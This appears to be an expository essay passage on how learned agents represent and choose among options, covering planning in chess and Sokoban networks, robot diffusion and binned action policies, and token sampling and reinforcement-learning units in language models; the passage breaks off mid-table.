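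Leela's design makes this testable because the network keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller network did not. These puzzles are more likely than ordinary positions to need look-ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in a normal game.

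Their main technique was *activation patching*. They changed one detail of a position so that the winning move no longer worked, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for one square, at one layer, from the altered version into the original. If this lowered the probability the network gave the right move, those activations carried information the network used to choose that move.

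At the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also studied Leela's attention heads, which move information between squares. One head often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero lowered the right move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. Other heads carry information along the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square, the effect was at least this large in 60% of puzzles.

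Finally, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activations. It predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. A probe shows only that information is present, but the patching results show that Leela also uses information from that square.

This is evidence that the network represents one line of play, the winning one. Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines and say they didn't test for it. The network might represent the knight sacrifice and what follows, but not what would follow any other move.

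Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that how it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. He also reports evidence that it considers several possible sequences of moves. This comes closer to showing that Leela compares alternatives, though a network could represent two sequences without choosing between them on their merits.

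*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the 2024 tests on puzzles whose solutions the network seems to find and then "forget", to learn whether look-ahead had failed or something else had overridden it. According to the paper's subtitle, "learned priors override look-ahead". So when such a network misses a winning move, it may still have represented that move.

### Plans on a Sokoban board

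In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid to get each one onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error. "Model-free" means its designers gave it no simulator for predicting the results of its actions. The network has three layers and updates them three times before each step.

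Bush and colleagues trained probes to answer two questions about every square. From which direction will the player next step onto it? In which direction will the player next push a box off it? Each answer is up, down, left, right or never. If we draw the answers as arrows on the board, they usually join into routes from boxes to targets.

The routes grow over the first few updates, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several can grow at once. Some also change. In one level, a box's route first ran down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the player's way to another box, and then changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the arrows led from two boxes to the same target before one of the routes changed to a different target. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates,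 the arrows predicted the player's moves more accurately.

To test whether these plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with when they added random patterns instead.

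| Layer changed | Player's route: probe patterns | Player's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied a lot, but the probe patterns did better at every layer. A different internal state would therefore have led the network to take the long route, so the route was available to it in something like Schwarz's sense. This is true whether or not the network had represented the route before the researchers intervened.

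It is harder to say whether the network compares rival plans. A probe assigns only one label to each square, so it can't show two plans that push a box off the same square in different directions. The arrows mostly show one plan that changes over time. Bush and colleagues take these changes as evidence that the network evaluates its plans, and they suspect that some brief errors in a single layer are variations it is trying out. But a network could drop a blocked route because it is blocked, without scoring it against another. The evidence for evaluation also comes mainly from selected examples, whereas the route experiment covered 400 levels.

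Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan inside a Sokoban network that affects its behaviour and predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and that training rewards this even though the steps make no direct progress on the board.

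Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network stores its plan in "path channels", each tied to a direction. High activation at a square in one channel means that the network will push a box on that square in the channel's direction. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend the routes from square to square, and obstacles get negative values. The kernels encode how each action changes a position, so the network has learned part of a transition model that nobody built in. The paper confirms that plans grow from both ends and traces the process to particular weights. But joining a box to a target produces only one route, and the network would need a further step to compare it with another.

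One could test whether the network compares routes by making it represent one route as worse, leaving its representation of the other unchanged, and seeing whether its choice switches. Bush and colleagues' main experiment suppressed the short route and promoted the long one at the same time, so the result doesn't show whether the network compares them.

### A world model recovered from choices

Nobody designed the Sokoban network to learn how actions change the board. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent must learn this kind of information if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. By a world model they mean estimates of the transition probabilities p(*s′* | *s*, *a*) in a Markov decision process. Their theorem makes three sets of assumptions:

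- **The environment.** It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can see the complete state. The agent can also get from any state to any other.
- **The agent.** It receives a goal as part of its input, and its policy is deterministic. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.
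- **Competence.** For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.5, for example, it succeeds at least half as often as a perfect agent would.

They don't assume anything about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

Schwarz's robot illustrates how the proof recovers the model. Suppose its command *L* moves it left with a probability *p* of 0.8, and the engineer doesn't know *p*. She tells the robot to go to a certain square and send *L*, and to do this ten times. It can succeed either by moving left at most *r* times in the ten attempts or by moving left more than *r* times. The goal's design lets her tell from the robot's actions which way it has chosen. She then repeats the request with different values of *r*.

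| *r* | Chance of at most *r* moves left | Chance of more than *r* | What a perfect agent picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | More than *r* |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | More than *r* |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most *r* |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | At most *r* |

The robot switches when *r* reaches 8. A perfect agent would switch there only if *p* were between about 0.74 and 0.84, so the engineer has estimated *p* without looking inside the robot or watching the command work. More attempts would narrow the range, but the robot would have to be competent at longer goals. She can do the same for every combination of state, action and next state.

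An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point. The theorem limits the resulting error in the estimate of *p*:

error ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *p* = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of depth 65, and at most 0.05 at depth 257. So even an agent that often fails must encode accurate probabilities if it is competent at long enough goals. It may still be badly wrong about rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, the limit on the error at depth 257 is about 0.012, which is larger than the probability itself.

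Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't extend to short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals about the next state. For these, Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure is guaranteed to recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities. Suppose an agent must open a door by pressing one of two buttons, and can press only once. It needs to know only which button is more likely to work. It will press the same one whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.6 and 0.5, so we can't infer them from its choice.

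Chess and Sokoban also fall outside the theorem. A captured pawn never returns and a box pushed into a corner stays there, so a player can't get from every position to every other. The networks in these studies have one fixed aim, so an engineer can't give them a series of new goals and watch where their choices switch. The theorem also requires the agent to see the complete state, a condition that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims in its title to relax.

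### Predictions without comparison

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A robot could contain nothing but an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation, written by someone who knew that *L* works 80% of the time. The engineer could recover *p* just as well by asking this robot the same questions, even though it only looks up one entry at a time and never compares anything.

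The policy in the table implies predictions about alternatives, because its choices for many different goals fit only certain values of *p*. But to find out whether an agent considers alternatives, we have to know what happens inside it when it makes a particular choice. An agent can also have a good model and choose badly. Richens and colleagues point out that their procedure may fail to recover what an agent knows if the agent makes planning mistakes, while a probe might succeed.

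In the toy position at the start of the section, the rules made the pawn advance an option for both the search program and the policy network, and we can criticise either for not playing it if it was the better move. We can also say that the search program rejected the advance because of Black's second reply. We can't say this about the policy network just because it gave the move a probability of 0.24. We would need evidence from inside the network that it represented Black's reply and that this lowered the logit for the pawn advance.

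## A robot arm with a continuum of movements

The chess network has one output for each move on a fixed list. An arm with seven joints can turn each joint by any amount within its limits, so its designer can't list every possible movement. The arm's policy instead outputs a vector, an ordered set of numbers such as one target angle for each joint.

Some policies output a single vector. Others define a probability density *p*(*a*) over all possible vectors *a*, and the probability that the movement falls in a region *R* is

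P(*R*) = ∫ *p*(*a*) d*a*, taken over *R*

Suppose the density for one joint is a normal distribution with a mean of 30 degrees and a standard deviation of 10. The joint turns to between 29 and 31 degrees with a probability of about 8%, and to between 29.9 and 30.1 degrees with a probability of about 0.8%. The probability of exactly 30 degrees is zero, as it is for every other exact angle, including the one the joint actually turns to.

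We therefore can't require that the policy give a movement positive probability for it to count as an option. Jeffrey's formula is also undefined for a single movement, because it uses probabilities conditional on the option, which here has probability zero. An engineer can still value a single movement by averaging over smaller and smaller regions around it, as long as the value changes smoothly there.

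Even then, there may be no best point, as with the car's infinitely many steering angles. Suppose an obstacle covers every position from −0.5 to 0.5, including both edges, and a shorter detour is always better. For every safe path, there is a better safe path closer to the edge. The engineer can solve this by requiring a margin, for example by making 0.6 the closest position the arm may pass.

The options could be the policy's parameters, but these also vary continuously, so the engineer still couldn't list them. If a policy outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of the arm's seven joints, it sets 14 numbers, and a random-number generator draws the movement from the distributions they define. Treating these numbers as the options resembles Jeffrey's idea that an option is a set of probabilities. The network's weights are parameters too, but training sets them and the robot can't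 change them while it moves.

Strictly speaking, a digital controller can give only finitely many commands. If it stores each angle as a 32-bit number, a command made up of seven angles has 2²²⁴ possible bit patterns, or about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷. These commands are the arm's control states in Schwarz's sense. Engineers treat them as a continuum because there are too many to go through one by one.

### The average of two routes

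Engineers often train robot policies by behavioural cloning, in which a network learns from recorded demonstrations to do what a person did in the same situation. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass the obstacle at −1 and half at +1. If the network outputs a single number *y*, its average squared error is

½(*y* − 1)² + ½(*y* + 1)² = *y*² + 1

The error is lowest at *y* = 0, where it equals 1. A network that copied either route would have an error of 2. Training therefore favours a path through the middle of the obstacle, which nobody demonstrated, and more demonstrations of the same two routes wouldn't help.

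Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, found this failure in four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 routes. A network that predicted a single path never succeeded. It also failed every attempt when a real surgical robot had to grasp tissue in one of two demonstrated ways. Another policy learned only one of those ways and succeeded 85% of the time, so the robot had to use a demonstrated way but didn't have to learn both.

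### From noise to a movement

Diffusion and flow-matching policies avoid the average by starting with random numbers and gradually turning them into a movement. To train a flow-matching policy, engineers mix a demonstrated action *a* with random noise *z*:

*x* = *ta* + (1 − *t*)*z*

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the demonstrated action. The network receives the mixture, *t* and the robot's observations, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action, *a* − *z*. Many pairs of *a* and *z* could have produced the same mixture, so the network learns their average direction.

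For the obstacle, with noise from a standard normal distribution, we can calculate the ideal answer. The average destination of a draft movement *x* is

*m* = tanh(*tx* / (1 − *t*)²)

and the draft should move at a rate of (*m* − *x*) / (1 − *t*). The table follows a draft that starts at 0.40 and takes four equal steps.

| *t* | Draft *x* | Average destination *m* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
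| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | |

The average destination starts at 0, like the output of the network trained on squared error, because pure noise contains no information about the route. As *t* increases, a positive draft becomes more likely to have come from a demonstration at +1, so *m* moves towards +1 and the draft follows. A draft that starts at −0.40 moves the other way, to −1. Half of all starting numbers are negative, so the ideal policy uses each route about half the time.

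Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, used a related method. Their network predicts the noise in the draft, and each step removes some of it:

*x*ₖ₋₁ = α(*x*ₖ − γ ε(*o*, *x*ₖ, *k*) + fresh noise)

Here *o* is what the robot observes, ε is the network's prediction, and α and γ are numbers from a fixed schedule. The step number *k* counts down to zero.

One of the 15 tasks used to test the method required a real robot arm to push a T-shaped block onto a target. The policy produced a short sequence of future positions for the pushing tool, and the arm carried out part of each sequence before the policy produced another. The arm succeeded in 95% of trials, while the best versions of two earlier methods succeeded in 20% and 0%. Producing several steps together also helps the arm keep to one route. In a simulated version of the task, a third method kept switching between going left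 and right.

### When the route is settled

In the table, the starting number 0.40 determines that the arm will pass at +1. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a flow policy's action is a deterministic function of the initial noise and the observation. The later steps still matter, because changing the draft from 0.24 to −0.24 at *t* = 0.50 would send the arm the other way. But no step works out where both routes lead and picks the better one. If a diffusion policy adds fresh noise at every step, its draft can switch routes partway through, so the first draw alone may not determine the result.

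The noise therefore has the same role as the seed in the chess network, and both routes are possible only if we let the noise vary. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) treats selecting the noise while the robot is running as a separate problem. Although the policy doesn't compare alternatives, a program could do so by trying several draws, predicting the result of each movement and sending the best one to the motors.

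Some draws lead to neither route. With the four steps above, a start of 0.02 ends at 0.22, inside the obstacle, and about 4% of starts end between −0.5 and 0.5. More steps would reduce this share for the ideal policy, but a trained network may still change its output too gradually as the noise varies. Datres and colleagues prove that such a network can't give substantial probability to many widely separated routes. To do so, a network needs either sharp transitions or "bridge" regions of noise that lead to invalid movements. On their two tasks with 16 routes, about half of the noise they sampled between routes fell in these bridges. The policy succeeded in 47% and 41% of trials, although it had learned nearly all the routes.

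Training can also determine the robot's route before it is switched on. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned the T-shaped block 180 degrees away from its target, so that pushing it clockwise and anticlockwise were equally good. They balanced the two directions in every batch of training data and trained ten diffusion policies from different random seeds. On average, each policy pushed in its more frequent direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten never changed direction across their 50 runs. The more frequent direction varied between seeds, so the shape of the block doesn't explain the bias.

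Zhang and colleagues also calculated the denoising steps directly from the demonstrations, without training a network, and this version used both directions about equally. The loss of a route is therefore a fault in what the networks learned, not a necessary result of diffusion. This could matter if something blocks the clockwise route, because the arm can still push the block anticlockwise, but this policy may have almost no noise that leads it to do so.

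Chi and colleagues reported that their policy approached the block equally often from the left and the right. Pan and colleagues tested a flow policy from a different, symmetric starting position and found that every sampled movement went to the same side. The training method doesn't guarantee that a policy keeps both routes, so an engineer has to sample the policy to find out.

Zhang and colleagues propose pairing each demonstrated action with similar noise during training. This gives different routes their own regions of noise without anyone labeling the routes. On three simulated tasks with two routes each, it made the less common route 6.0 to 14.6 times as frequent.

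### 2²⁸⁰⁰ movements

Designers can get a finite list back by dividing each number's range into bins. *NORA* (2025) describes a common scheme with 256 bins for each dimension of movement. With seven joints, the number of options at each step is

256⁷ = 2⁵⁶ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶

There are 2⁵⁶ possible actions at each step, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than two years to finish. If the policy produces a block of 50 steps, there are (2⁵⁶)⁵⁰ = 2²⁸⁰⁰ possible blocks, a number with 843 digits.

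Binning is popular in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Each movement is usually also described by seven numbers, which control the hand's position and rotation and the gripper's opening. According to *Physical AI* (2026), RT-2 writes the bin numbers as text, while OpenVLA replaces rarely used tokens in a language model's vocabulary with bins.

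The network can output 256 probabilities for each of the seven numbers, or 1,792 in all, so like a person it doesn't have to list all 7.2 × 10¹⁶ options. Movements can also be encoded in fewer tokens. For a robot with two arms and 16 numbers per step, a block of 50 steps takes 800 tokens with ordinary bins. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that a method called FAST needs as few as 32. FAST describes the whole block as a sum of waves and merges common combinations of numbers into single tokens, so one token may not correspond to any particular joint or moment.

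Bins prevent the averaging failure when the network has only one number to choose. It can give the bins at −1 and +1 a probability of one half each and the bin at 0 almost none. But a similar problem appears when the network chooses several numbers independently. Suppose it gives "left" a probability of 0.51 at the first step and 0.49 at the second. If it takes the more probable bin each time, the arm starts left, then turns right and hits the obstacle. Both probabilities may be accurate, since about half of the demonstrations went each way, but no demonstration went left and then right.

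*When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) compares binned and continuous outputs on the same underlying model. It uses 512 bins per number and blocks of 24 steps, and tests the robot on RoboCasa, a set of simulated everyday tasks. *Guidance* in the table sharpens the probabilities by comparing the model's predictions with and without the observation and favouring the bins that the observation makes more likely.

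| Output | How the model produces it | Success on RoboCasa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous | One pass, trained on squared error | 38.8% |
| Continuous | Flow matching | 52.7% |
| Binned | One pass, every number chosen independently | 27.1%, or 49.2% with guidance |
| Binned | One time step after another | 42.8%, or 48.3% with guidance |
| Binned | Repeated revision of the whole block | 52.3%, or 53.9% with guidance |

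The best binned and continuous results differ by only 1.2 percentage points. How the model coordinates its numbers makes a much bigger difference. By the researchers' measure, repeatedly revising the numbers produced about a fifth as many blocks of conflicting alternatives as choosing each number independently. Yi and colleagues say that binned outputs consistently beat continuous ones when the model makes a single pass, but on RoboCasa this is true only with guidance. *The Compression Gap* takes the opposite side, claiming in its full title that discrete tokens limit how well these models scale.

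Yi and colleagues also found that their networks learned which bins are close together, although the basic design doesn't encode this. In the network that revised its output repeatedly, the internal vector for every bin the researchers examined was most similar to that of a direct neighbour. So the network has 512 separate labels for each number but treats nearby labels as variations of the same movement.

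### What a high success rate leaves open

*Physical AI* presents π0 as the standard example of a robot model with continuous outputs. One network processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller one produces a block of movements by flow matching. Pan and colleagues trained π0 further on LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 simulated manipulation tasks, and compared the usual flow-matching version with one trained on squared error.

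| Part of LIBERO | Flow matching | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | 97.4% | 92.6% |
| Goal | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Spatial | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| LIBERO-10 | 81.6% | 78.0% |

The squared-error version should have done much worse if the demonstrations often contained two incompatible routes. Datres and colleagues estimate that LIBERO averages only 1.01 to 1.03 routes per situation, so there are rarely different routes to average. Pan and colleagues also averaged 64 movements from a flow policy at every decision in the simulated task with the T-shaped block. The policy scored 0.95, compared with 0.97 when it used one movement at a time. The average would probably have done much worse if the 64 movements had gone around both sides of the block.

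A robot model can therefore do very well on these benchmarks without keeping any alternatives. *MARS Policy* (2026) aims to keep several routes only at the moments when they matter, and to act deterministically otherwise. Those are also the moments an engineer would examine to find out what a robot could have done.

### Regions and skills

A binned policy can't output an angle between two bin centres, even though the motors could turn the joint to that angle. If the engineer instead sorts a continuous policy's recorded movements into bins, the divisions exist only in her description. Bins are useful for computation but a poor guide to which differences matter, because in both cases two almost identical movements can fall on opposite sides of a boundary and count as different options.

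Grouping the movements into regions by outcome works better. The obstacle example has three regions, in which the arm passes on the left, hits the obstacle or passes on the right. The arm can also reliably do the first and third. With motors accurate to a millimetre, it can't reliably pass at exactly +1, but it can reliably pass somewhere on the right. An engineer who complains that the arm hit the obstacle needs only these three options. If she complains that it passed too close to a glass, she has to divide the right-hand region further, just as more detailed worlds separate the rows of a Cartesian frame.

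The gap between such regions can have several causes. On a flat table, it comes from an obstacle in the robot's surroundings, because a left-hand path can't gradually change into a right-hand one without hitting the obstacle. If the arm can also lift its hand over the obstacle, the two safe regions join. Datres and colleagues mention a gap that comes from the arm's own body. The same hand position may be reachable with two sets of joint angles, such as elbow up and elbow down, with no valid set in between. But their formal definition takes the regions from the demonstrations, so a gap might only mean that nobody demonstrated the movements in the middle. A route that nobody demonstrated isn't on the list of options, even if the arm could easily take it.

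A named skill, such as "open the microwave", groups movements over a longer time. Researchers in reinforcement learning call these skills "options", though the word means something different in decision theory. Each option has three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. "Open the microwave" might start whenever the door is shut and the hand is free, and stop when the door is open.

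Chi and colleagues used a simulated kitchen with seven objects, where each demonstration completes four tasks in any order. If each object has one named skill, there are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 840 ways to choose and order four of them, which an engineer can list and check. If a component of the robot's software selects skills by name, the names correspond to real control states, and "it could have opened the microwave first" means that this component could have selected another name. But if one network produces all the movements directly, an observer may have added the names afterwards. Chi and colleagues' policies produced movements directly and still completed at least four tasks in 96% to 99% of runs.

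A robot can have a varied record of skills without having had a choice of skill in any one situation. Pan and colleagues ran several policies 1,000 times in this kitchen, and the deterministic ones completed the tasks in about as many different orders as the flow policy did. Small differences in what the robot observed were enough to change the order. For example, a network might always open the microwave first from one starting position and always move the kettle first from another. The recordings would then contain both orders, although the network had only one for each position.

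## A language model that writes one token at a time

Like a robot policy with binned outputs, a language model picks from a fixed list at every step. The list is its vocabulary of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model builds a reply by adding one token at a time. When people criticise a model, they usually say it should have refused a request or looked something up first, and they rarely object to a single token. A refusal can begin with many different tokens.

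Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers. The harness, which is the software around the model, lets it look up orders and issue refunds. A customer asks for a $30 refund on an order that is too old to qualify. We can describe what the assistant does next in at least four ways.

| Unit | Example | Alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token | "Sorry" | Every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 |
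| Sentence | "Sorry, this order is too old for a refund." | Every string of tokens up to some length |
| Tool call | Refund $30 on order 4471 | Two tools, each with many possible inputs |
| Whole task | Settle the complaint without paying | As many as the shop cares to distinguish |

The list of tokens is complete and easy to write down, but "Sorry" can begin either a refusal or an apology that comes with a refund. A reply of 20 tokens can be any of 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ strings, though most are meaningless and a great many of the rest mean the same thing. There are also many possible tool calls, because the refund tool allows a different call for every order and amount, and a tool that runs code would allow one for every program. Only the list of ways to settle the complaint is short, and somebody has to decide which replies count as the same way.

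The assistant also can't select a whole sentence in one step. Two refusals that both begin with "Sorry" don't differ until a later token, so in stit logic the assistant isn't yet choosing between them when it writes "Sorry".

### The network and the sampler

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a loop in which two separate parts are involved in choosing each token. A neural network takes the prompt and the text so far and gives every token a probability. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The loop repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end.

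The network's raw outputs are logits, like those of the chess network. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest logit:

P(*a*) = exp(*z*ₐ / τ) / Σ exp(*z*ᵦ / τ)

Engineers can also remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens, and top-*p* sampling keeps tokens, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to more than *p*. Here is how these settings affect three possible first tokens, with invented probabilities.

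| First token | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ close to 0 | τ = 1, top-*p* with *p* = 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sorry" | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Sure" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.33 |
| "Which" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the sampler draws "Sure". The network's calculation explains why "Sure" had a probability of 0.3, but the sampler's random draw determined that it came up this time. The sampler has no information about refunds, and it would treat the same three numbers in the same way if they stood for chess moves. Selecting a token involves both weighing the options, which the network does, and picking one, which the sampler does, so only the two together can be said to select.

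At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most likely token instead. The network's output alone then determines each token, so the first token for this prompt is always "Sorry", whatever the seed. Chatzi and colleagues cite evidence that language models perform worse when they have to write deterministically.

Nor does temperature zero produce the most likely reply. Suppose that "Sorry" can continue in several ways, all of them refusals, and the likeliest continuation has a probability of 0.25. "Sure" nearly always continues in one way, with a probability of 0.9. The probabilities of the two full replies are

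Likeliest reply that begins with "Sorry": 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15

Likeliest reply that begins with "Sure": 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

The assistant writes the first of these at temperature zero, although the second is more likely as a whole string. If we group the replies by meaning, refusing is again the more likely option, with probability 0.6. Whether the assistant "favoured" refusing therefore depends on whether we compare individual tokens, whole strings or meanings.

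### A rhyme before its line

The sampler draws only the next token, but the probabilities it uses may already depend on a word the model will write much later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. In one couplet, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model ends the second with "starving rabbit". The model might have written most of the second line before finding a rhyme, or started from "rabbit" and written a line that leads up to it.

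The researchers described the network's activity in terms of *features*, patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable ideas, such as a particular word. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. Anthropic reports that when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. Such changes changed the line only when the researchers made them at the line break.

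So a different internal state would have led to a different line, as in the Sokoban experiments. The network also represented two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", at the same time. But the experiments don't show that it wrote "rabbit" because it compared the two and rated "rabbit" higher. The features are approximate, since they come from a second network that the researchers trained to reproduce the first one's calculations.

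*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter test, which counts a model as planning only if one representation helps to cause both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases, such as when a feature for "accountant" makes a model write "an" instead of "a" before that word. On couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that other language models have planning circuits that resemble those in Haiku. It also cites earlier work in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers. The models often wrote reasoning that justified the wrong answer, so the answer must have influenced the reasoning before the answer appeared in the text.

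An engineer could run a similar test on the shop's assistant. She would look for a refusal feature that is active at the end of the customer's message, suppress it, and see whether the reply changes. If it does, the network was already preparing a refusal before the sampler drew "Sorry".

### The unit that training rewards

The engineers who train a model also have to choose a unit. In reinforcement learning for language models, the model often writes a group of replies to the same question, and a checker gives each complete reply a score *r*. The *advantage* of reply *i* measures how it did against the rest of its group:

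*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of four replies score 1 and the other two score 0, the advantages are +1 for the replies that scored 1 and −1 for those that scored 0. Training makes the tokens of the higher-scoring replies more likely and those of the lower-scoring replies less likely.

A complication arises because engineers divide a large batch of replies into parts and update the model after each part. By the second update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the replies. A common method from 2024, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), corrects for this separately at each token *t*:

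*w*ₜ = (new probability of token *t*) / (old probability of token *t*)

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replace these ratios with one for the whole reply of *n* tokens:

*s* = (*w*₁ × *w*₂ × … × *w*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Both methods multiply the advantage by the ratio and use *clipping* to limit how far one update can go. In GRPO, a token in a good reply stops contributing to the update once its ratio rises above a limit. Zheng and colleagues' method, GSPO, applies the limit to the ratio for the whole reply, so the whole reply stops contributing.

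Suppose a good reply has four tokens with ratios of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.67. In the paper's main experiment, GRPO's upper limit is 1.27, so it leaves out the first token and uses the others with weights of 1, 1 and 0.67. For GSPO, *s* is about 1.0012, which is above its upper limit of 1.0004, so it leaves out the whole reply. If the last ratio had been 0.666 instead of 0.67, *s* would have been about 0.9998, and GSPO would have used all four tokens with the same weight.

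Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba argue that the correction should apply to the same unit as the reward. The checker scores whole replies, and they say a ratio based on one sampled token is too noisy to correct anything. They trained a version of the company's Qwen3-30B-A3B model on mathematics and programming. With the same amount of computing, GSPO achieved better training accuracy and benchmark results than GRPO, even though the share of tokens it ignored was about a hundred times larger.

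GSPO helped partly because of the model's design. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a *mixture of experts*, which means that it uses only some parts of its network, called experts, for each token. After each update, about 10% of the experts used for the same reply were different, which made the ratios for single tokens fluctuate. GRPO needed a special procedure to handle this, but GSPO did not.

The explanation may need some correction. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that the same model's learning curves mostly overlapped when it was trained with and without the sequence-level weights. Both versions still clipped whole replies, which suggests that clipping produces most of the method's effect, though the paper calls this evidence preliminary. Even if the paper is right, the method still accepts or rejects each reply as a whole.

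GRPO and GSPO don't identify which token was a mistake, because they give every token in a reply the same advantage. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that GSPO's single ratio hides differences between tokens even further, and the paper combines the token and sequence levels. Other methods use units between a token and a full reply, such as parts of sentences in *SSPO* (2025) and longer segments of reasoning in *HISPO* (2026).

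The choice matters more when a reply includes several tool calls. Suppose the assistant looks up the right order, then refunds the wrong amount and fails the task. If the checker scores only the result, training makes the correct lookup less likely along with the wrong refund. *Workflow-R1* (2026) optimises sub-sequences of a conversation with several turns, which is closer to treating each turn as an action. *ACLArena* (2026), by contrast, uses GSPO for agents that work through long tasks, on the grounds that corrections at each token are too unstable over so many steps. Zheng and colleagues also offer a variant for conversations with several turns that allows a different advantage for each token. To set those advantages, someone must still judge how good the lookup was by itself.

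### The same noise, a different token

After the assistant has refused, the shop may ask what it would have written if it had begun with "Sure". An engineer can replace "Sorry" with "Sure" and run the model again, but the sampler will use new random numbers. The reply might then differ because of the changed word or because of the new numbers. To isolate the effect of the word, she has to reuse the original random numbers.

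Chatzi and colleagues do this with the *Gumbel-max* method. For each token *a*, the sampler draws a random number *g*ₐ from a bell-shaped but lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the *a* that maximises log P(*a*) + *g*ₐ

This picks each token with exactly the probability the network gave it. But the randomness is now a separate list of numbers that the engineer can save and reuse. Suppose there are two tokens, A with noise of 0.30 and B with noise of 0.50.

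| Probabilities of A and B | Total for A | Total for B | Chosen token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
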